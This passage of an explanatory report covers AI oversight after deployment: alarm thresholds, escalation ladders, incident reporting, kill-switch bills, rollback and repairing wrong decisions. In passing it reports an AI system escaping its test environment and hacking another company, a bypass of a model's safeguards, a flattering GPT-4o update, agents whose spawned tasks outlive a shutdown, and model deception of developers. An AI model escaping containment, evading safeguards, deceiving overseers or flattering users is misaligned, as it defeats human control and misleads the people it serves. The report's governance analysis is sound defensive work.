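In both cases, the deployer needs to record what staff did after each prediction and compare similar people whom staff treated differently. The comparison is imperfect because doctors tend to act fastest on the patients who look most ill. Random assignment would make it more reliable. A lender can reasonably charge the standard rate to a few randomly chosen riskier applicants, but a hospital could hardly justify hiding sepsis warnings from doctors who already rely on them.

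### The arithmetic of alarms

A team that watches many signals will get false alarms even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the loan programme runs 40 independent checks a day, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%.

That is about 146 false alarms a year. If four real problems start each year, staff will see about 36 false alarms for each one. In practice, many checks overlap, since a rise in risk scores also raises refusals, so the same number of false alarms would fall on fewer days.

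Raising the thresholds reduces false alarms but delays finding real faults. Suppose the tool handles 400 applications a day and normally refuses 20% of them, or 80. A fault that raises the refusal rate to 25% would add 20 refusals a day.

| Alarm rule | False-alarm rate per check | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more refusals in a day | About 1% | 52% each day |
| 110 or more refusals in a day | About 0.02% | 14% each day |
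| 465 or more refusals in a five-day week | About 0.02% | 97% each full week |

The programme notices the fault after about two days on average with the lower daily threshold and about seven with the higher one, by which time roughly 100 more people have been wrongly refused. The weekly count catches nearly every such fault within its first full week and almost never raises a false alarm, because random ups and downs partly cancel out over five days. A sensible programme would use the weekly count to detect slow drift and keep a high daily threshold for sudden breakdowns, such as a tool that refuses everyone.

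Totals can also hide harm to a small group. If one district sends 20 applications a day and its refusals double from four to eight, the programme's total refusals rise only from 80 to 84. Separate checks for each district would find this, but they produce more alarms, and each check covers so few cases that it may need a month's data rather than a week's.

The number of alarms also has to fit the number of people who can investigate them. Nasdaq's system can generate hundreds of high-risk alerts per second, according to Lanzolla and colleagues, and surges overwhelm the review teams. Investigators record why each alert was or wasn't justified, and developers use these notes to adjust the thresholds. The loan programme should do the same, and if a check has raised 50 alarms without finding a fault, it should change the threshold or remove the check.

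### How much monitoring happens in practice

Many American hospitals have adopted predictive models without checking them locally. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy with their own data, and 44% had done so for bias. Hospitals were counted even if they had done only one evaluation, so the share that kept checking was probably lower.

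National records of failures don't fill this gap. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found 182 recalls, which affected 60 of the devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that testing before release missed many problems. A recall can be a software correction or a withdrawal, so these figures don't show how many patients were harmed.

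The other 890 devices may have been safe, or nobody may have noticed their errors. Adverse-event reports can't establish which. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports about AI devices in the FDA's database. They consider the system poorly suited to AI because its reporting categories work better for a device that breaks than for one that slowly loses accuracy. A doctor also has to connect the harm with the software before reporting it, which is hard when a tumour missed by AI looks like any other missed tumour.

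### The study of 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to measure the effect of monitoring. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures based largely on news reports. Removing scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases outside their subject left 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They then used software to search the reports for keywords and other signs that the organisation involved had followed provisions of the EU AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk.

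The organisation's own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits revealed the other 456. The study rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the EU AI Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues call monitoring a plausible direct contributor to compliance, but they don't claim to have shown causation.

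Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this evidence. An organisation that monitors its systems may also have better managers, more money and more careful engineers, any of which could improve its conduct. The sample leaves out most problems that organisations find and fix quietly. If internal monitoring had caught another 2,000 problems that never became public, its share of all detections would be 82% instead of 5%.

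A more basic problem is that the study counted the way an incident came to light as one of its two indicators of compliance with the monitoring requirement. Detecting an incident internally therefore raised the compliance score that the study then compared with internal detection. The very small *p*-value (below 0.001) makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it doesn't correct for the link that the scoring created between compliance and internal detection.

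"Non-compliant" is also a misleading label for the 77.1% of incidents without public evidence of monitoring. A company may monitor a system without telling journalists, and many of the incidents happened before the EU AI Act existed or fell outside its scope. The researchers did not compare the software's ratings with legal experts' ratings, though they recommend doing so in future work.

The study does give deployers a reason to take outsiders seriously, since outsiders exposed nearly all the failures that became public. A complaint such as the baker's should therefore be treated as a warning and sent to the people who monitor the tool as well as the office that answers letters.

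### An escalation ladder

An alarm helps only if someone has to respond to it. An escalation ladder sets out in advance who decides, how quickly, what that person may do, and what happens if they don't answer. For the loan tool it might look like this:

| Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Permitted action | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A count crosses its threshold | Duty analyst | One working day | Check 50 of the affected files | The head of lending takes over |
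| Three or more serious errors in the 50 files | Head of lending | Four hours | Restrict: officers decide the affected cases without the score | The restriction starts |
| Errors continue for two days, or nobody can tell which cases are affected | Programme director | Two hours | Suspend the tool in every branch | The suspension starts |
| Staff haven't fixed the cause after 30 days | Board | 14 days | Stop using the tool for good | The suspension continues |

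The second trigger, three or more serious errors in a sample of 50 files, is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. If the true rate of serious errors is an acceptable 1%, only 1.4% of samples will reach that threshold. If the rate has jumped to 10%, 89% of samples will. A threshold of one error would restrict a sound tool in about 40% of checks.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers, recommends naming a deputy as well as a decision-maker at each level. Without a deputy, an organisation could miss a four-hour limit because the only person who can switch off the score is on holiday. The article also advises organisations to rehearse a shutdown and record how long it takes and what else stops working.

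The last column matters because it means a manager can't keep a faulty tool running simply by not replying, but has to say so and sign the decision. The default should be whichever state does the least lasting harm while people work out what is wrong, which isn't always "off". A water company, for example, should fall back on its conventional controller, because pumps with no control at all could flood a street.

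Automatic restrictions will sometimes interrupt a tool that works, and a malicious applicant could try to trigger them with a flood of fake applications. It helps to let junior staff pause the tool but require a senior person to restart it, since pausing a working tool for a few hours usually does less harm than being slow to pause a faulty one.

The global bank whose fraud alerts went to the wrong teams eventually drew up something similar. It mapped the steps an alert goes through, gave analysts clear authority to close weak alerts, and wrote rules for when to suppress, investigate or escalate one. Customer-service staff contacted clients only after the fraud team had reviewed the case. Lanzolla and colleagues report that these changes reduced delays and overload.

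### Why deciding can take longer than seeing

Suppose loan refusals jump on a Monday and the analyst notices the same day. The head of lending thinks a new branch explains it. Two days later the figures rule that out, and someone suggests the cause is the credit bureau, which takes three days to reply. The legal team then asks whether suspending the tool would amount to admitting fault. An engineer needs only ten minutes to suspend the tool, but the programme doesn't do so until two weeks after the first alarm.

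Most of those two weeks are what Titus calls interpretation latency. In The Connected Ideas Project's *Governance Latency by Design*, he attributes it partly to an organisation's habits in raising problems and taking responsibility. Incentives probably matter as much. The manager who suspends the tool has to explain the backlog the next morning, whereas the people harmed by waiting are strangers who may never learn what happened. New evidence also keeps arriving, so the manager can always justify waiting another day.

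The programme can shorten the argument by agreeing on how much certainty it needs. A restriction is worthwhile if

*p* × *h* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that the fault is real, *h* is the harm it would do each day, and *c* is the daily cost of the restriction. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a fault is wrongly refusing 20 people a day, and each refusal costs the applicant $1,000. The expected harm is 0.3 × 20 × $1,000 = $6,000 a day. If having officers work without the score costs $2,500 a day, the programme should restrict the tool, even though the alarm is more likely to be false than real.

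These numbers are guesses, and a manager who dislikes the answer can change them, so it is better to estimate *h* and *c* before any alarm, when nobody has a decision to defend.

### Duties to tell the authorities

Organisations must report some problems externally. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and the GDPR requires organisations to report breaches of personal data. American rules on medical devices set reporting requirements for manufacturers and hospitals. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, passed in 2025, does so for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI.

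| Rule | Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisation responsible for the data | A breach of personal data, unless risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |
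| US device rules | Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| US device rules | Hospital | Death or serious injury | 10 working days |
| California's frontier law | Frontier developer | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if the danger is imminent |

The baker's refusal would probably not trigger any of these duties. The GDPR's 72-hour rule concerns lost, altered or leaked data, and a single wrong credit decision is unlikely to count as a serious incident under the EU AI Act. A tool that refused thousands of people because of their ethnicity could well count, but someone would have to find the pattern before it could be reported. The deadlines start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, so they don't speed up detection.

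Most of these rules also leave out near misses, such as a dangerous recommendation that a nurse happened to catch. Bureau of AI reports that an updated version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would introduce civil penalties for near misses. Near misses expose problems with little or no harm, so lawmakers should impose penalties only for hiding them. Penalizing the near misses themselves would give staff a good reason not to record them.

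### Emergency shutdown powers

In the second half of 2026, American lawmakers proposed making the government the highest level of escalation, with two recent events in mind. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In July, an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

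The June order shows why a restriction has to be technically possible. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so an order aimed at some users forced it to suspend access for everyone worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it.

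None of the main proposals had become law by early December:

| Proposal | Trigger | Who gives the order |
|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | Imminent danger that the developer cannot or will not contain | The state |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| SAFE AI Act outline | "A serious and immediate danger" | Federal government |
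| FRONTIER Act, July version | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce |

California moved quickly toward AI shutdown legislation. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom only asked experts to consider a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). By late November, he wanted lawmakers to approve a shutdown power within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, 2026). On 7 December, state senators introduced a package that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

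The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. A company that ignored a shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. According to Roll Call, a federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. The SAFE AI Act's trigger comes from a statement by Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That bill's sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

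Critics say these triggers are too vague. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, call it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Bureau of AI, working from summaries of the proposals, objects that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement, so officials would have to decide under pressure what evidence is enough. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised California's full report for its detailed guidance on shutdown powers, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

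The criticism applies less to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a specified kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the act defines "imminent" only as "present or impending" and gives no probability, so officials could reasonably disagree about whether a 1% chance of disaster within six months qualifies.

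The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) also describes the bill's limits on the power. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the developer can demand a hearing where the Secretary must justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, which conflicts with the AI Kill Switch Act's plan to give Homeland Security a similar power.

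Unlike the loan programme's ladder, the bill has no default that protects the public. An independent verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the summary gives no deadline for the Secretary's answer. If the Secretary does nothing, the model keeps running, and if an order expires, the model returns to service. These defaults protect companies from an official who abuses the power, which is a reasonable fear after June, but they leave the public with the risk whenever the government is slow.

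Some vagueness is unavoidable, because nobody can list every emergency in advance and a developer could design around an exact threshold. Lawmakers could instead list events that require a decision without dictating the outcome. The FRONTIER Act's definition of critical safety incidents already provides a suitable list, including stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. These events currently trigger only a report. The bill could also require the Secretary to decide within, say, 48 hours whether to issue an order, and to give reasons either way.

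These powers would rarely apply directly to an orange-zone system. A loan tool that wrongly refused 10,000 people would fall far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so the programme, its ordinary regulator or a court would still have to decide whether to stop it. But the orders could affect deployers indirectly. If the loan programme's agent runs on a frontier model, an order against that model's developer could shut down the agent within hours. The programme's ladder therefore also needs a trigger for suddenly losing access to a vendor's model.

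## Rolling back the system and repairing its decisions

After the head of lending suspends the loan tool, applications keep arriving, and the people it wrongly refused still have no loan. The programme has to get a sound version running again, decide new applications in the meantime, and review the old decisions. Each task needs its own preparation, and an organisation that is good at one may be very bad at another.

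| Task | What to prepare | How to rehearse it |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version | Stored copies of the model, its settings and sample data in the format it expects | Run last week's applications through the old version, check the results and time the switch |
| Run the service without the AI | Trained staff, spare hours and an order of priority | Have one branch work without the score for a day every three months |
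| Repair past decisions | Logs from which staff can list the people affected, with their contact details | Invent a fault and time how long staff take to produce the list |

### What each hour of delay costs

Suppose a larger system makes 500 decisions an hour, day and night, and 2% of them are wrong. Staff take 48 hours to notice the errors, 72 hours to agree that they have to act, and 4 hours to switch the system off. Thirty percent of the wrong decisions cannot be corrected.

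(48 + 72 + 4) hours × 500 = 62,000 decisions

62,000 × 2% = 1,240 wrong decisions

1,240 × 30% = 372 people left harmed

Each hour therefore adds three people whose harm is permanent. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Hours until the stop | Wrong decisions | People left harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 124 | 1,240 | 372 |
| Execution is instant | 120 | 1,200 | 360 |
| Detection takes 24 hours instead of 48 | 100 | 1,000 | 300 |
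| Interpretation takes 8 hours instead of 72 | 60 | 600 | 180 |
| Staff can't repair 15% of errors instead of 30% | 124 | 1,240 | 186 |

Deciding within 8 hours whether to shut the system down spares 192 people, while a perfect off switch spares only 12. *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, a practitioner's article in Communications of the ACM, describes a similar imbalance in finance, where software flags fraud in milliseconds and human compliance approvals take days. But if deciding faster leads to four needless shutdowns for each real fault, the programme has to weigh the delays these cause against the 192 people spared.

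Better repair helps almost as much as faster interpretation, and it is the only item in the table that an organisation can still improve after the system has stopped. The 30% probably changes with how long repair takes. An applicant who gets her loan within a week may keep the lease on her shop, but after two months the lease will be gone.

The calculation also leaves out any errors made by whatever replaces the system. If staff working by hand get 1% of cases wrong, each hour saved prevents five wrong decisions instead of ten.

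### Restoring an earlier version

The old model works properly only with its threshold, the code that prepares its inputs, and data in the format it expects. Suppose the credit bureau has switched from reporting debts in dollars to cents since the programme last used version 2.3. The restored version will treat a $40 unpaid bill as $4,000 and refuse people it would once have approved.

The trading firm Knight Capital made a 2012 software failure worse by going back to old software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator, describes the failure. Knight was replacing a function it had not used since 2003 with new code on eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code used a marker on incoming orders that had once activated the old function. When marked orders reached the eighth server,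 they activated the old function, which could no longer tell when an order was complete and kept trading. In 45 minutes, the firm made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, and it eventually lost over $460 million.

While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had the old function, so marked orders now triggered it there too. The earlier version had been harmless only while no order carried the marker. To return to a safe state, Knight would have had to stop the marked orders as well as restore the code.

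Disconnecting the whole system first would have avoided this. But Knight had no procedures for responding to such an incident, and the SEC concluded that the firm's technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The staff could also have found the problem before trading opened, when an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

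A rehearsal can cause losses. In October 2011 Knight used test data for a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and one trading desk was still using that data to quote prices on Monday morning. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Every rehearsal therefore needs to end with someone confirming that the live system is back on live data.

The AI technical standard that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released for federal government agencies in July 2025 divides the decision to roll back between software and people. The system should return automatically to the last stable version after a critical failure of a kind the agency has defined in advance. For any other failure, a person should analyse it and decide what to do next. Agencies should also check that a new version is healthy before sending work to it, move the work across in a controlled way, and protect data from corruption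 during a rollback. These criteria all use "should", which is weaker than the "must" in the standard's rule on shutting a system down for good.

For the loan tool, ten refusals in a row would be a good trigger for automatic rollback. If the tool normally refuses 20% of applicants, and their cases are independent, the chance that any given ten are all refused is about one in ten million. A person should review a gradual rise in refusals, because it may have an innocent explanation.

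The criteria leave agencies to decide which version counts as "stable", and Knight's experience suggests they should be strict. Knight had moved part of the old function's code in 2005 without retesting it. The loan programme could allow automatic rollback only to a version that has handled current data correctly in the past month. If no version qualifies, the system should automatically stop and hand the work to officers.

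Some rollbacks require a human decision, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Users had seemed to like the update in small trials before its release, so an automatic rule based on user ratings would probably have kept it.

OpenAI first changed GPT‑4o's standing instructions as a stopgap, then spread the full rollback over about a day to keep the service stable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a botched rollback could have caused a second incident. The loan programme could likewise send every recommended refusal to an officer immediately, then carefully restore the old version overnight.

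### Running the service without the AI

A programme that has used AI for a few years probably has too few staff to do the work without it. Suppose the loan programme receives 400 applications a day, and its 20 officers can decide 450 with the tool. After a rollback, each officer can decide only 15, so the team decides 300 and the backlog grows by 100 a day.

After ten working days without the tool, 1,000 applicants are waiting. Once the tool returns, the team can clear only 50 extra cases a day, so the backlog lasts another 20 working days and a two-week outage causes six weeks of delays. To avoid any backlog, the programme would need 27 officers, so it should have at least seven trained people it can borrow from other work.

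If it can't find seven, it has to decide who waits. An applicant whose lease expires on Friday loses more from a week's delay than one who plans to open next year, so the programme shouldn't simply take applications in order of arrival. It should write down the order of priority before an outage, and ask for the relevant dates on the application form so that officers can sort by them.

The working day without the score tests whether these plans are realistic. If officers in the branch decide nine cases instead of 15, the programme learns that it would need 45 officers to work without the tool, and it learns this while it can still switch the tool back on. Some of these days should fall in busy weeks. They also let officers practise judging a file unaided, which is useful even though the evidence on how quickly people lose such skills is mixed.

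Information Age's *Australia sets AI standards for public sector* notes that the Australian standard expects business continuity plans as well as rollback. Such a plan is hard to keep realistic, because automation can enlarge a job until nobody could do it by hand. Australia's welfare agency used to investigate about 20,000 possible overpayments a year manually. In 2015 it began a scheme to review every discrepancy its computers had found since the 2010–11 financial year, which eventually raised roughly 750,000 debts. Staff could not have kept up that pace manually. An agency can pause debt collection with little harm, but it can't pause benefit payments, so it needs a cruder way to keep paying, such as repeating last month's payment and correcting the amount later.

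### When a vendor controls the model

A deployer that uses a vendor's model over the internet has no copy of it. Once the vendor retires the model, the deployer can't go back to it, even if it recorded the version number, and can't rerun old decisions to find out which ones a fault affected. When the vendor announces that it will retire a model, the deployer should run its standard test cases through that model one last time, keep the results, and settle any open complaints that depend on rerunning a case.

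A model can also become unavailable without notice, as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did after an American export-control order on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the security concern, so customers could not have known how long the suspension would last. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls (message reproduced in Willison, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

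That left about 12 working days without the models. If the loan programme had depended on Fable 5 and fallen back on its 20 officers, it would have built up 1,200 undecided applications.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were unaffected. A customer could have switched to Opus 4.8 that evening, but unless it had already tested its agent on that model, it would have been releasing an untested system in a hurry. A different model may respond differently to the same instructions and need a different threshold. The loan programme can prepare for such a switch by running a second model on a small share of its applications each month, without letting it affect decisions.

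An older model from the same company protects the programme against an order aimed at particular models, but not against the company's collapse or a fault in its data centres. To guard against those, the programme needs a second vendor or a model that it can store and run on its own machines. The stored model may be less capable and cost more to run. A simple scoring formula on a spreadsheet may be a better backup, because officers can check its arithmetic.

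### Finding the people affected

To repair the 1,240 wrong decisions in the earlier example, staff first have to find them among 62,000. Ten reviewers spending two minutes on each file would need about 30 working days to read them all. If they catch 60% of the errors, 496 people will still have wrong decisions.

Good logs make the search much smaller. Suppose they show that the fault affected only applicants whose data came from one credit bureau, a tenth of the total. The same reviewers can then read all 6,200 files in three days. Alternatively, the programme can run the stored inputs through a corrected version of the system and list the decisions that change, which should take hours. Rerunning the inputs misses cases where the stored input is wrong, as with the baker and the stranger's debt. Someone has to correct those inputs first or check the cases by hand.

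Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used software much simpler than AI, is the best-documented example of a repair without such logs. A person's benefits depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual incomes, so the software spread each year's income evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would assign her $1,000 for every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. If she couldn't produce old payslips to explain the difference, the agency could bill her for an overpayment that had never happened.

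The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry. The government persisted with it for almost three more years before announcing, on 19 November 2019, that the agency would no longer raise debts from averages alone.

*Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021) describes the first year of repair after the announcement. Manthorpe was the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. He found that the agency's computers had no marker to show which debts came from averaging, so staff had to examine each debt by hand. They looked for people with the same income fortnight after fortnight, a pattern that averaging tends to leave. In February 2020 the agency widened the search to groups it had left out, which added more than 97,000 averaged debts. The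 final count was 525,648.

The agency kept collecting each debt until someone had classified it. It told the Ombudsman it couldn't freeze only the debts from this scheme, because its software spread a person's repayments across all their debts. Manthorpe thought the agency should have been able to freeze them all at once and restart collection on the valid ones later. This is hard to dispute, since pausing a valid debt for a few months costs little. In April 2020 the government did pause debt collection nationwide because of the pandemic.

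Other effects of the debts continued after the stop. People who owed money could not get an advance on their benefits, even after the agency had established that the debt came from averaging. As late as September 2020, the agency had identified 5,833 people who were still paying off such debts through private arrangements, such as bank transfers. For the first six months, the agency did not write directly to anyone about what it was doing.

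An extra field in each debt record, stating whether the debt was based on payslips, bank statements or an average, would have prevented much of this. The agency could then have produced its list in an afternoon. The loan programme already logs the data source, model version and threshold behind each decision. Its rehearsal should use a fault nobody prepared for, such as "the bureau sent wrong debts from 3 to 5 March". If staff need a month to identify the affected applicants, the logs are incomplete.

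### Paying people back

In May 2020 the Australian government decided to refund every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and by November most people had their money back or their debt cancelled. That was quick for a job of this size, and the Ombudsman found that the agency had mostly run the refunds as efficiently as possible. The agency still expected to miss between 2,000 and 6,000 debts. People could query its decision online, but it had no plans to write to those it had judged ineligible, who might have kept waiting to hear.

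Refunds didn't compensate anyone for the years of worry. In late 2022 about 400,000 people received payments from a first class action, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, but 54% got less than $300. Lawyers reopened the case after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a court approved another $475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. The money was due before the end of 2026, seven years after the scheme stopped, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

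The payments needed their own law, which parliament passed in September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Without it, the authorities might have counted the compensation as income and cut the recipients' benefits. A loan programme could similarly harm the baker if it reopens her application and requests a new credit report, because the extra request may lower her credit score.

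England corrected a mass error far more quickly in August 2020. After the pandemic cancelled school exams, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set grades, and nearly 40% of them came out lower than schools' assessments. Four days after the results, the government let each student have the higher of the two grades. It could do this because Ofqual had every school's assessment on file, as Zinner points out. Individual appeals would have taken far too long for students waiting for a university place. The repair had a drawback, since schools had been generous, and more so in some subjects than in others.

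This kind of blanket repair works when a reasonable substitute for each decision already exists and an undeserved benefit does little harm. A lender couldn't approve everyone it refused during a fault, because some of those borrowers would default and end up worse off. It could instead store a simple formula's score beside each AI recommendation and first reopen the applications where the two disagreed.

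People shouldn't have to apply for corrections that the organisation can make itself. The Australian agency paid refunds automatically to people who still received benefits, since it had their bank details. Former recipients had to log in and supply theirs, and some never did. In October 2026 the government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation for unlawful benefit suspensions, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). Some will probably miss the invitation or distrust it. Applications make sense for losses that the organisation can't see, such as a forfeited deposit, but they should be in addition to an automatic correction.

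An organisation may also be tempted to suspend people's rights while it works out what went wrong. In October 2020 two Australian agencies discovered a different error in how they had apportioned income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia and the Department of Social Services* reports that the agencies did not tell him about it until February 2023, and that by then they had paused the reviews people had requested of older debts. Unlike a pause in collection, which protects the people affected, a pause in reviews leaves them with the debt and no way to contest it.

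### What resists reversal

An AI agent can act on systems that its deployer doesn't control. If the loan programme's agent has emailed a refusal to the applicant's landlord, restoring last week's version won't unsend the email. Before release, the programme should sort the agent's possible actions by how they can be undone:

- It can edit or delete a draft at no cost.
- It can recall a payment only until the recipient's bank has paid it out.
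- It can't take back personal data that someone else has read.

Actions in the last group should wait for a person's approval or at least sit in a queue for a few hours.

The agent's memory can carry a fault into the restored version. If the faulty agent saved a note that applicants from one district are unreliable, the restored version may read the note and keep refusing them. The programme therefore has to store dated copies of both the model and its memory, and roll them back together.

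The *Agentic AI addendum*, announced by Australia's Digital Transformation Agency in June 2026, asks agencies for kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning, so that they can contain harm and restore the last known safe state. It also asks them to remove or repurpose the memory, tools and logs of an agent they retire for good, so that nothing keeps access it no longer needs. An agency that does this too soon after an incident could delete the only record of what the agent did. It should first copy the logs somewhere the agent can't reach, and keep them until the repair is finished.

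Decisions also spread through other organisations' databases. A lender may report a default to a credit bureau, other lenders may download the report, and one of them may raise the borrower's interest rate in response. If the report was wrong, correcting the original record doesn't correct the copies. Article 19 of the EU's GDPR requires an organisation that corrects personal data to inform everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The lender can do this only if it kept a list of recipients. Even then, it can't force a lender in another country to reopen a decision.

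Legal deadlines can also make a wrong decision permanent. Michigan brought back human review for new findings of unemployment fraud in August 2015, but Zinner notes that the debts and wage deductions from earlier findings remained in force. People had 30 days to appeal, and many learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refunds. The deployer or a court can order an inexpensive repair, extending the deadlines for everyone affected, before anyone knows which decisions were wrong.

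Missed treatment is the hardest harm to repair. If a triage tool ranked patients with chest pain too low for a week, the hospital can't undo the delay. It can still call the patients it sent home, and it should start with those for whom further delay is most dangerous, even if others visited earlier. It needs a list of these patients within hours. A list that is 90% right on the first evening is more useful than a perfect one a month later, because doctors can act on it while some of the harm is still avoidable.

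### Can one off switch contain an incident?

Smith (2026) writes in an opinion article, *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, that "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." There is good reason to doubt the switch, because it stops what a system does next, and the most persistent harm in Robodebt and Michigan came from decisions already made. An agent may also have started other agents or scheduled tasks that keep running after someone turns it off.

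Agents are even harder to contain when they belong to different organisations. Suppose the loan agent wrongly tells a broker's agent that the baker has been refused, and the broker's agent cancels her reservation on the shop. Switching off the loan agent doesn't restore the reservation, and the programme may not know it was cancelled. An Australian study by the Gradient Institute, described in GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents*, concludes that such interactions create risks that no single organisation can fully see, control or manage. At a minimum, the programme needs contacts at the organisations whose agents deal with its own, and a standard message telling them which decisions to disregard.

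Knight Capital is strong evidence for having an off switch. Its staff spent 45 minutes diagnosing a system that was still trading and losing an average of about $10 million a minute. Disconnecting it early would have prevented most of the loss. In the 500-decision example, too, stopping the system spares three people every hour, whatever happens to the decisions already made. An off switch is therefore necessary, and the argument against it is only a reason not to rely on it alone.

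People also hesitate to use a switch that turns off the whole service, which adds to the hours spent on interpretation. ISACA's *The AI Intervention Layer*, an article from an association of IT auditors, describes a choice between letting a system proceed, constraining it, escalating to a person and stopping it. The loan programme could build its controls on similar lines:

1. Hold all outgoing refusals and payments in a queue.
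2. Take away the agent's access to outside systems.
3. Stop it from starting new cases, and send these to officers.
4. Shut down the agent and everything it has started.

Junior staff can use the first control on a weak suspicion. If they do so 8 hours after detection instead of 72, the programme gets most of the benefit of fast interpretation without staff having to be sure. But each extra control needs its own test, and in a fast incident people can lose minutes choosing among them. Where losses mount by the minute, as they did at Knight, staff should be told to shut everything down first and work out the cause afterwards.

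## Keeping oversight current as systems change

The loan programme wrote its stage gates, set its alarm thresholds and measured its officers' catch rate for one version of the tool, used in one way. A year later, the programme may be using a different model, or using the same model for a bigger job. In either case, the old results no longer show how well the programme is supervising the tool.

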